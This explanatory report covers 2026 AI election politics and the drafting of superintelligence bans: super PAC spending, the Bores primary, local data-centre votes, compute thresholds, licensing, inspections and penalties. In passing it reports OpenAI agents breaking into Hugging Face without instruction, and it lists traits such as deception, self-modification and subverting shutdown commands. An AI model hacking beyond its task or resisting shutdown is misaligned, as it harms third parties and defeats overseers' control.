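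Polls on which issues people care about most are less encouraging for campaigners. Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had grown in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th, Rogelberg reported in June. AI may have risen since then, after the Hugging Face attack and the alarm in the autumn, but it would have to rise a long way before many voters chose a candidate because of it.

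### Questionnaires and pledges

A questionnaire puts the same questions to every candidate for a seat, so voters can see who avoids the subject. A few volunteers can write one in an evening. It should ask for specific commitments, such as "Will you co-sponsor the Sanders–Casar bill?", because voters can check the answers later. "Do you support safe AI?" is useless because everyone will say yes. The volunteers should send the questions well before the primary, set a deadline and publish every reply, along with the names of candidates who sent none. A US charity may run a questionnaire only if it doesn't favour a candidate.

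The largest effort of this kind in 2026 came from Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) describes its plan to question candidates for Congress, governor and state attorney general. The topics included transparency, children, jobs, national security and whistleblowers, but Axios does not list a pause or a ban. Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, so candidates have a good reason to reply, but also to write whatever they think it wants to read.

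Journalists can also ask candidates for their positions. In August, reporters asked likely Democratic candidates for president in 2028 whether they supported Sanders's proposed pause, and none answered directly, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). A month later, Cappelletti found possible candidates rushing to publish AI plans. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight, but neither had taken a position on a pause.

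A pledge asks the candidate to promise something specific. More than 15 candidates signed the AI Pact, a set of five promises that included mandatory safety reviews for AI models and a right to sue over harm that models cause. The organisers kept the wording mild so that candidates in swing seats could sign without opposing construction jobs. All the signers were Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent who ran for the Senate in Nebraska and lost to the Republican Pete Ricketts. Public First's Republican super PAC had spent about $263,000 supporting Ricketts before the primary, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. Ricketts wants to keep AI chips away from foreign adversaries. Two groups that both want tighter rules on AI can therefore end up on opposite sides of a race.

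A pledge only works if breaking it hurts the politician politically. Most Republicans in Congress have signed a promise to the group Americans for Tax Reform that they will not raise taxes, and they largely keep it because they expect a primary challenge if they don't. The AI Pact is too new for anyone to have tested whether breaking it has similar consequences.

### Scorecards

A scorecard rates sitting politicians on what they have done, which is harder to fake than a promise. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from one (AI sceptic) to five (AI booster). Rouhandeh reports that on data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

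The single score can hide a lawmaker's positions on particular issues. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, had welcomed data centres as the state's lieutenant governor. As the politics shifted, he sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. Nobody could tell from his score of 3.2 how he would vote on superintelligence.

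Volunteers who want to make a scorecard on frontier AI have little to work with, because Congress has held so few recorded votes on the subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but voters can't use such a lopsided vote to compare senators. Until there are closer votes, volunteers can count co-sponsorships, signatures on letters and questions at hearings. They should publish their method with the scores, because a senator's staff will look for mistakes first.

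### Who paid for the election campaigns

Individuals may give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle, but foreigners without permanent residence may not give. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts, and in 2026 two networks of them opposed each other over AI.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on election filings, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. Public First formed a few months later to counter it and wants stronger safeguards. The figures for Public First's two main spending arms come from Transformer's tracker, including *Jobs and Democracy PAC*. Neither network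 campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

| Group | Raised | Spent for or against candidates | Largest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | $80.8 million | $37.6 million | $8.2 million against Alex Bores |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First, for Democrats) | $20.7 million by 30 September | $18.5 million by 1 December | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
| Defending Our Values PAC (Public First, for Republicans) | $8.4 million by 30 September | $7.9 million by 1 December | $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz |

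These filings don't list every donor. About $15.4 million of the money that Jobs and Democracy PAC raised came from Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Public First Action claimed in June to have raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its one known large donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Dario Amodei himself gave $1 million to the network. Some critics suspect that Anthropic is promoting rules that would suit its own business, as Citation Needed's *Public First* notes. Leading the Future also has a non-profit, Build American AI, that keeps its donors secret.

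Other money came from outside the two networks. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million to help Bores, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Meta set up a super PAC for California state elections and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars through it, according to Built In's *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future*.

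AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is a large sum for one issue, but only about 2 per cent of the $3.69 billion in outside spending on congressional races reported in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*.

### Primary elections and the defeat of Alex Bores

Primaries suit a small, determined group because fewer people vote and all the candidates belong to the same party. In a district that always elects one party, the primary decides who goes to Congress. Citizens need to check the rules early because New York, for example, lets only registered party members vote and sets the deadline for changing party months before the primary. Britain has no equivalent because the parties choose their own candidates, and its strict limits on local spending rule out American-style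 super PACs.

The main AI contest of 2026 was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8 million against him. Groups connected to Anthropic, together with Larsen's super PAC, spent around $18 million for him, according to City & State (2026). Bores lost on 23 June to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. With 85 per cent of the votes counted, Lasher had 39 per cent and Bores 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

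The candidate Leading the Future spent money to defeat lost, but that spending may not have caused the loss. The losing side spent more than twice as much. Lasher was the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and ran on housing and affordability, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Rogelberg adds that observers expected Lasher to win and that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Lasher won by about four points, so any of these factors could have decided the race.

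The attack may even have helped Bores. Piper (2026) wrote in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, the day before the vote, that he had gained support after Leading the Future went after him. Advocates quoted on the website of Encode, a group that wants AI regulation, took his close second place as proof that voters liked his criticism of the industry. They have an interest in that reading, and nobody knows how Bores would have done without spending by either side.

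Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue the same regulation Bores wanted, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation either. He told the AI companies that he wouldn't take cues from either of them. Manhattan voters who cared most about AI had two acceptable candidates, so the first condition for electoral force, a difference between the candidates, was only weakly met.

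Both networks were also trying to influence politicians who weren't on the ballot. Bores warned that the spending against him would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the super PACs were partly signaling that anyone who leads on AI regulation without the industry will face attacks from one network and get support from Public First's. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Bores's defeat was unlikely to scare future candidates away from AI safety.

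Elsewhere, both networks' candidates nearly always won their primaries. Partway through the season, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their elections, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Every candidate Public First had backed, apart from Bores, had won. These records are weak evidence of influence, because super PACs can choose to back safe favourites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite over the whole year, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

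The only one of the 28 to lose was Jesse Jackson Jr., a former Illinois congressman whom Leading the Future had backed with more than $1 million. His 2013 guilty plea in a fraud case (Fortune, 2026) gave voters another reason to hesitate.

Many voters who saw advertisements funded by AI money would not have known of the connection. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm ran an advertisement calling Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the advertisement never mentioned AI, and the closest it came was his support for technology investment to "defeat China". If an advertisement like that wins votes, it doesn't mean that the voters share the donors' opinion of AI.

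### General elections and the South Carolina upset

The two networks grew cautious after New York. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from election filings that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The biggest exception was South Carolina. Leading the Future spent about $5 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican who had taken over her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website around the name. A poll published on 28 October showed them tied at 48 per cent, and Andrews won in a state that usually elects Republicans easily.

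The nickname probably lost Graham some votes, but she had also been in the Senate for only a few months, and Andrews attacked her as a choice of Washington insiders. Andrews also promised lower costs, an end to the war and better health care. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the Democrats won control of Congress that night, and gives anger over data centres part of the credit for Democratic victories. But a general swing against the president's party would have hurt Graham in any case. Comparing South Carolina's swing with that of similar states where nobody campaigned on data centres could help separate the two effects.

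The Ohio result is even harder to interpret. Groups sceptical of AI spent more against Jon Husted than against any other candidate, and he lost to the former senator Sherrod Brown. But the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out, and Brown was already well known in the state. Husted's bill on electricity costs is better evidence than his defeat that the issue mattered, because he changed his behaviour before anyone had voted.

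The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races nationwide that had a result by 4 November, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Newspapers quickly reached the same conclusion about outside money after the 2012 elections, CJR recounts. Such conclusions are unreliable because donors send money to candidates who are in danger of losing, so there would be expensive defeats even if every dollar had won votes. Graham might have lost by more without the $5 million.

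The defeats could still matter if legislators become less afraid. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency super PACs' influence over Congress came from a reputation for dominance, which the results have now damaged. The same may be true of Leading the Future, which began with around $100 million and became known for its campaign against one state legislator, Bores. But it still has just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns like that one.

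### Local votes on data centres

Citizens have won most often in local votes, where they decide the question themselves. In the spring of 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose by about two to one to restrict future data centres, according to E&E News' *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*. Monterey Park, California, then banned them by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. In September, Nottingham, New Hampshire, approved a 12-month moratorium by 1,335 to 143, according to Connecticut Public's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* (2026). On midterm election day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports.

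Procedures vary, so organisers first find out whether their state lets citizens put a measure on the ballot or whether the council has to do it. A lawyer should draft the text, because opponents will look for legal flaws. Business groups challenged the Port Washington measure in court. Volunteers then collect signatures from registered voters, aiming well above the legal minimum because officials reject some. A handful of volunteers is enough in a town of a few thousand voters, but a proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution against large data centres needed more than 400,000 signatures to reach the ballot.

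These measures win so easily partly because people don't want data centres near their homes. Seven in ten Americans would oppose one in their area, according to Gallup. The towns' reasons were mostly local too. Supporters in Monterey Park cited air quality, drinking water and electricity bills, and Nottingham's moratorium gives the town time to study land use and the cost to its budget. People could support either measure without having an opinion on superintelligence, and a company that promised cheap power and quiet cooling might satisfy many of them.

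A local ban also does little to slow frontier AI, because the developer can build somewhere else. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* notes that city restrictions have much less effect than a state ban or a national moratorium would. Local bans could slow the industry if enough places adopted them to make sites scarce. So far their clearest effect has been on politicians. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had been enthusiastic about data centres, but during the 2026 campaign he imposed a temporary moratorium on building them and said they had "dug their own grave" in his state.

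## Lawmakers: drafting a ban or a licensing system

A ban on superintelligence is harder to draft than a ban on data centres, because legislators have to describe something nobody has built instead of naming a kind of building. The description has to be clear enough for engineers to know what they may do and for a jury to convict one who ignores the ban. The US Constitution requires this clarity in criminal laws, and judges strike down those too vague for an ordinary person to understand.

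The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Sanders–Casar bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House), would ban superintelligence permanently, pause work on advanced AI and set up a licensing system to follow the pause. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the UK Parliament, would ban superintelligence and some of the research that leads to it, but has no licensing system. A milder American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require federal testing before release.

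### What the law restricts

The US bill's definition of superintelligence appears to have narrowed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the same day, Sanders's office also described the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. The bill introduced on 23 September appears to cover only systems that exceed human performance. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and both Cappelletti and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) use the word "exceeds".

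The word "match" would have covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals people at most mental tasks. On the day of the summary, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested it might qualify as AGI, Axios reported. Under that wording, a prosecutor could have quoted him in court. "Exceed" gives OpenAI a defence, but the strength of that defence depends on which people the model has to exceed. A model can outperform the average adult at most written tasks and still do worse than the best specialist in each. A drafter can settle this by stating whom the model is compared with, such as a professional with five years' experience, and which tests decide the result.

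The other half of the US definition covers systems that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. The blogger Ganglani (2026) argues in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a narrow system, such as one that can design a pathogen and do little else, could qualify under this half alone. That probably stretches the definition too far, since the system would also have to carry out the plan. But the bill separately bans precursors, which according to Roll Call include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

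ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by the threat a system poses to the state, rather than by comparison with people. A system meets the definition if it could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This is closer to the loss of control that campaigners fear, and it leaves a highly capable but harmless system legal. But it is hard to test, because nobody can run a trial in which a model tries to overthrow the government. Experts would have to infer from smaller experiments whether a system meets the definition.

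The UK draft therefore relies heavily on its rules for precursors. It requires the government to monitor resources, chiefly compute, and developers to take precautions against improving four AI skills: breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. It also bans work on "accelerants", which are research aims that would bring superintelligence closer. The draft names one, automated AI research. None of these rules has any content until the Home Secretary issues regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for that.

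### Compute thresholds

The US pause would start at once, so it needs a test that developers can apply on the first day. Stan reports that it covers systems trained on 10²⁵ operations or more. The usual estimate, parameters (N) times tokens (D) times six, gives a training compute (C) of

C = 6ND

The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which is 2 operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about 4 more. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes

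6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) = 9.9 × 10²⁵

or about 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and roughly equal to the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

Many current models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the rule counts only those towards N. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion work on any one token, would take 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations for the same 33 trillion tokens and would fall just below the US threshold. The rule also covers only the stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Developers then train it further by having it attempt problems and rewarding success, which can take a great deal more compute. A statute has to specify whether those operations count, because otherwise each company will choose the method that gives the lower number.

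Such a threshold could become outdated within a few years. Suppose the operations needed to train a model with a given ability halve every year. A model equal to today's 10²⁶ model would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations next year and fewer than 10²⁵ after about three years and four months. The pause would then no longer cover it, even though the law hadn't changed. Developers can also make a model more capable without using more operations to train it, either by training a small model on a large one's answers or by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let ordinary firms exceed the threshold with products that nobody worries about.

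A drafter can let an agency adjust the number. ControlAI's draft contains no number, but it lets the Home Secretary set thresholds for the precursor skills. Crossing one would be evidence of a prohibited improvement, not proof. A law without a fixed number should last longer, but a company couldn't tell from the Act alone what it may train.

### Two test cases

Astra is a good first test case. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so Astra is almost certainly above the US threshold and the pause would stop work on a successor. We can't tell whether Astra is a superintelligence under the US definition without the missing comparison with people. It is much easier to tell whether it has a precursor trait. According to the magazine Reason, the bill defines these as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody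 could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. The first on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and a leading model that writes software well almost certainly has it.

The UK draft would be more lenient towards Astra. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without being told to, so the company's models evidently have the hacking skill. But the draft's offences cover improving a skill, so a model that already has it is legal. Unless a court found that Astra could already subvert the state, OpenAI could keep selling it in Britain but couldn't train a model there to hack better. The Home Secretary could still restrict Astra's use in an emergency.

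The second case is a university team that wants to protect hospitals. It takes a small open model with 30 billion parameters and trains it on another billion tokens, so that the model can break into a copy of a hospital's network unaided and report the weak points. By the 6ND rule, the extra training takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/50,000 of the US threshold, so the pause wouldn't affect it. The precursor ban might, because hacking is one of the listed traits and the ban, as Reason describes it, has no minimum size. If the ban did apply, the foundation that paid for the project would be breaking the law too.

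Under the UK draft, the researchers could go to prison for life. Section 7 treats work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence. The hospital's permission doesn't help much, because a tool that can break into the copy can break into the original. Section 7(3) rules out the defences that the team meant well or that the hacking was a by-product of other research. The team could argue that the model doesn't act independently, if a researcher directs each step, or that the improvement wasn't material. But ControlAI defines "material" only for section 13, which deals with precautions, and not for section 7.

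A permit for defensive research or an exemption for systems weaker than a stated benchmark would solve the team's problem. But AI companies also describe their work on hacking as defensive, so they could seek the permit too.

### The objection that the bill bans today's AI

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November 2026 that, by its sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use. Sanders and Casar had warned in their September press release that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill would ban both traits. Schlangen also cited a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's part in the research. He conceded that people could argue about whether that counts as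 "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

The sponsors' best reply is to admit this and defend it. They proposed the bill because current models have these abilities, and Sanders and Casar would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or subverting shutdown commands. A company could then keep its model once those capabilities were removed. According to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a second defence. He argues that laws often regulate categories whose limits need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

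This reply is reasonable for hacking, if developers can reliably remove the ability, but it works badly for AI research. A model that reads papers and writes good code can help to build its successor, and developers can't remove that ability without ruining the model for the programmers who pay for it. If the first trait on the list is read literally, the bill would take the best coding models off the market. The sponsors can argue that the ban is worth losing those models, but then the bill is no longer a narrow ban on a future technology. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, which is true but doesn't answer Schlangen.

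A narrower law would ban the activity instead of the ability. Casar has talked about a "skinny bill" in the new Congress that would ban recursive self-improvement, and he thinks it might attract Republicans. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. A definition would have to exclude routine engineering, since Ganglani notes that even automated search for the best training settings is a weak form of self-improvement.

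ControlAI has tried to write such a definition. Its draft bans AI research by systems that act with "material autonomy", meaning that they shape the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. A fully automated laboratory might therefore remain legal if an engineer clicked "approve" twenty times a day. For the precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", and a drafter could close this loophole by adding those words to the definition of material autonomy.

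### Who decides

The Sanders–Casar bill would create a cabinet department with a board of scientific advisers. A new department can hire specialists and has no older mission to compete with this one, but it takes years to build, and the president chooses its head. Hawley and Blumenthal would use the Department of Energy, which already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and can handle secret tests.

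The UK draft gives the decisions to the Home Secretary, who oversees policing and domestic security, rather than to the department that promotes the technology industry. The Home Secretary may delegate enforcement to another public body, and the AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate. The ban also binds the Crown, so the government couldn't build what it forbids companies to build.

American drafters have to spell out the agency's powers because, since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If Congress wants the department to decide which systems count as superintelligence, the bill has to grant that power explicitly.

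### What a developer has to show

After the US pause ended, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan. Roll Call adds that they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

A full licensing procedure has more steps. A company with a charter files a plan for each large training run, stating the expected compute and abilities, the tests it will run and the results that would make it stop. The department replies within a fixed time. The company reports test results at agreed points during training, and outside testers examine the finished model. The department then approves the release, refuses it or attaches conditions, and it can withdraw approval after an accident.

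If companies only have to submit a plan, they can start training immediately, whereas a true licence makes them wait for approval. The law also has to specify what happens if the department doesn't reply. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed office will let applications through without reviewing them, and if it counts as refusal, a hostile administration can stop the industry by not replying. Requiring approval before public deployment leaves out a company's in-house use of a model, but the US bill partly covers this because its precursor ban extends to internal deployment.

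Deciding what should qualify for approval is harder. A requirement to prove safety would act as a ban for now, because no known method can guarantee a model's behaviour, as the AI Security Institute told Burnham. Some supporters would welcome a ban, but a drafter who includes this requirement should be aware of its effect.

Hawley and Blumenthal ask for less. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a guide to their bill, nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme. The programme would include classified evaluations, third-party assessments, and attempts to break the model's safeguards that are at least as determined as those of real attackers. Officials would report the results to the developer and draw up options, including nationalisation, for the most extreme cases. The government would learn a lot about each model, but a company could comply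 fully and still release a dangerous one.

ControlAI would have developers follow prescribed precautions. They would filter training data, avoid rewarding the four skills during training, and watch for related abilities that could spill over into them. Before issuing the rules, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament evidence that the precautions are adequate and go no further than necessary, and would have to review that evidence at least every six months. Given what the institute told Burnham, the Home Secretary would find it difficult to claim honestly that the precautions are adequate.

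Under the UK draft, developers who ignore the precautions risk more than a fine, because the breach can help prove recklessness, which the draft punishes as well as intent. Once someone's work has produced a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk of superintelligence. Prosecutors still have to show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped. But if the developer also broke the rules on precautions, and the breach was connected with the risk, that is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. The court gives developers no credit for precautions meant to manage a superintelligence after it exists.

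### Inspections and orders to stop

The US summary would have the department monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" but doesn't describe how. Under ControlAI's more detailed plan, designated suppliers of compute, such as large data-centre companies, would record who their customers are, how much compute each one gets and, if known, what it is for. Any supplier that suspected a breach would have to report it.

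Inspectors could enter business premises, but not private homes, at a reasonable time without a warrant. They could demand access to any AI system and test it with nobody from the company watching, except to give technical help. The company couldn't keep a record of the tests, which would make it harder to train the model to pass them next time. The draft doesn't solve the technical problem of telling from chips or logs what a computer had been doing.

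The Home Secretary could also issue a suspension notice if they reasonably believed that someone was breaking the law, or was likely to, and that the work could contribute to superintelligence. The draft sets no maximum length for these notices. An emergency direction would require no breach, only a belief that a system's capabilities are at or near a level that threatens national security. It would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament the reasons. The draft provides no appeal against either order, so a company would have to ask the High Court for judicial review, which examines whether a decision was lawful and rarely considers whether it was right.

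### Penalties

| Text and offence | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar: breaking the ban or the pause | Up to 20 years in prison | Dissolution |
| UK draft: developing or running a superintelligence, or automating AI research | Up to life in prison | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| UK draft: obstructing an inspector or disobeying a notice | Up to 2 years in prison, a fine or both | A fine |
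| Hawley–Blumenthal: deploying without federal testing | At least $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |

Sanders and Casar compare their proposed prison terms with the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Ganglani describes their "corporate death penalty" as a court order that shuts the company down. British courts would also have to confiscate a convicted developer's model and related material, and destroy whatever investigators didn't need.

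A fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains from the offence. The Hawley–Blumenthal minimum of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, less than 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion. Such a company might just pay the fine. A fine of 10 per cent of revenue would cost it $4 billion.

Severe penalties for individuals can also deter employees from reporting problems to regulators. Under the UK draft, an employee who is partly responsible for a company's offence also commits it. To defend themselves, employees must show that they did not intend to take part in the offending work, couldn't reasonably have known what it was, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who discovers the problem and stays to investigate may be unable to meet the second condition. The draft requires the Home Secretary to set up self-reporting and whistleblowing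 schemes within six months, but the offences take effect after three. It also protects whistleblowers only from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, while the offences that carry a life sentence are in Parts 2 and 3.

Several cross-references in the UK draft are wrong, and one of them, read literally, would leave an offence without a penalty. Section 13(9) makes it an offence to disregard the precautions. Section 20 is supposed to set the fine for that offence, but it cites section 13(7), which only requires the Home Secretary to review the evidence for the precautions. Someone probably added two subsections and forgot to update the reference.

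Section 6 has a similar fault. The sentence that orders the Home Secretary to list automated AI research should be subsection (2), but it is numbered as paragraph (c) of the definition above it. Every later subsection is therefore one number too low, and subsections (3) and (5) refer to themselves. Sections 18 and 25 cite a section 14(1), though section 14 has no subsections, and section 34 cites section 36 for a definition that is in section 35. A parliamentary clerk or a government lawyer could correct all this in an afternoon. British judges can also disregard an obvious drafting error, but they are cautious about doing so when the result is a criminal penalty.

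### When the restriction ends

The Sanders–Casar ban has no end date, but its pause would end when the new department is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. A Congress that disliked AI could keep the pause going for years by refusing to fund the department, while a president who liked AI could end it in months by appointing industry allies who would publish weak rules. "Fully staffed" is also an odd test because large government departments nearly always have vacancies.

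The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), which Sanders proposed in March, uses a different condition. Its moratorium on building data centres would last until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. That keeps the decision with elected legislators, but it also allows a minority in the Senate to prolong the moratorium by blocking the new law.

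A safer clause would list the rules the department has to issue and require an independent body to confirm that the rules meet a stated standard. It would also end the pause on a set date unless Congress votes to extend it. Supporters of a pause may dislike the end date, but without one, companies have a stronger reason to fight the whole bill.

ControlAI's draft has no end date either. Only a new Act of Parliament could lift the ban, and a developer who solved the safety problem could not apply for permission.

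### Rival countries

The most common objection to a domestic limit is that if American companies stop, Chinese companies will catch up and may build the decisive technology first, perhaps with less care. *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, a Washington Examiner opinion article against the data-centre moratorium, says that China is not slowing down. Researchers and investors might also leave for countries without such limits.

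How much a pause would hurt the United States depends on the size of its lead. If American companies are 12 months ahead and stop for 8 while their rivals continue at full speed, they will still be 4 months ahead. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States leads "by a lot". If he is right, a short pause would hurt the country less than he suggests. But the Sanders–Casar bill's pause would end only when a department is fully staffed, so nobody can do this calculation for it without knowing how long that would take.

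The sponsors' partial answer is export controls, which their summary includes among the means of preventing superintelligence abroad. Denying rivals advanced chips slows them without their consent. Rivals that copy American models would also slow somewhat if there were no new ones to copy. Neither effect would stop a determined government with its own chip industry.

Supporters of a ban also dispute what the winner would gain. They argue that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else, so beating China to it would be worth little. Most of the disagreement over China is about how likely control is, because someone who thinks it likely will see a ban as surrender, and someone who thinks it very unlikely will see the race as pointless.

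A British ban alone would barely slow the world's progress, because most frontier companies are American or Chinese and part of the British work would move abroad. ControlAI's draft covers activities if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. It would still cover Google DeepMind if the company ran London's experiments on computers in another country, but not if it moved the whole project. The case for a British law therefore rests on its influence abroad. The draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

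Neither text makes the domestic ban conditional on a treaty. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but did not endorse their ban. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

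A drafter could meet the objection with a clause that brings the limits into force only when named countries have adopted equivalent ones and inspectors can check them. The country would then lose nothing if the others refused, and its negotiators could show that their own legislature had already agreed. But every named country would have a veto, and each might wait for the others to act first. American states have tried this approach with an agreement to elect the president by national popular vote, which takes effect only when states with a majority of the electoral votes have joined. Maryland was the first to join, in 2007, and the agreement was still not in force at the 2024 election.

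The limits can instead start at once and lapse after, say, two years unless a treaty is in force, or the bill can let the president suspend them after certifying to Congress that a rival has started a training run above the threshold. This gives rivals some reason to negotiate, because they know that American restraint is temporary. But a president who dislikes the law could easily use the suspension clause to escape it, so the clause should require published evidence and a vote in Congress. A bill can also make only some of its limits conditional. A legislator who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable has no reason to wait for China before banning it, but could still make a pause on ordinary frontier models depend on a treaty.

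## Lawmakers: getting a bill heard and using other powers

A finished bill still needs time for debate and a vote, and the sponsors of the ban bills don't control that time. In the House of Commons, the government decides what MPs debate on most days. In Congress, the majority party's leaders and committee chairs decide. Members without a majority can still publish a text, question ministers or company executives, and try to attach a clause to a bill that will pass anyway.

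### Alex Sobel's bill

Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than a year later, Sobel, a Labour backbencher, complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the government had not introduced a bill to create them. He then introduced his own bill, which ControlAI had drafted, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

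Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP up to ten minutes in the chamber to argue for a new law. One opponent may reply at the same length. If MPs vote, they decide only whether the member may bring in the bill. A sponsor who succeeds gets some press coverage and a place in a queue. Parliament needs only a title and a short summary at that stage, so the full text may not exist yet.

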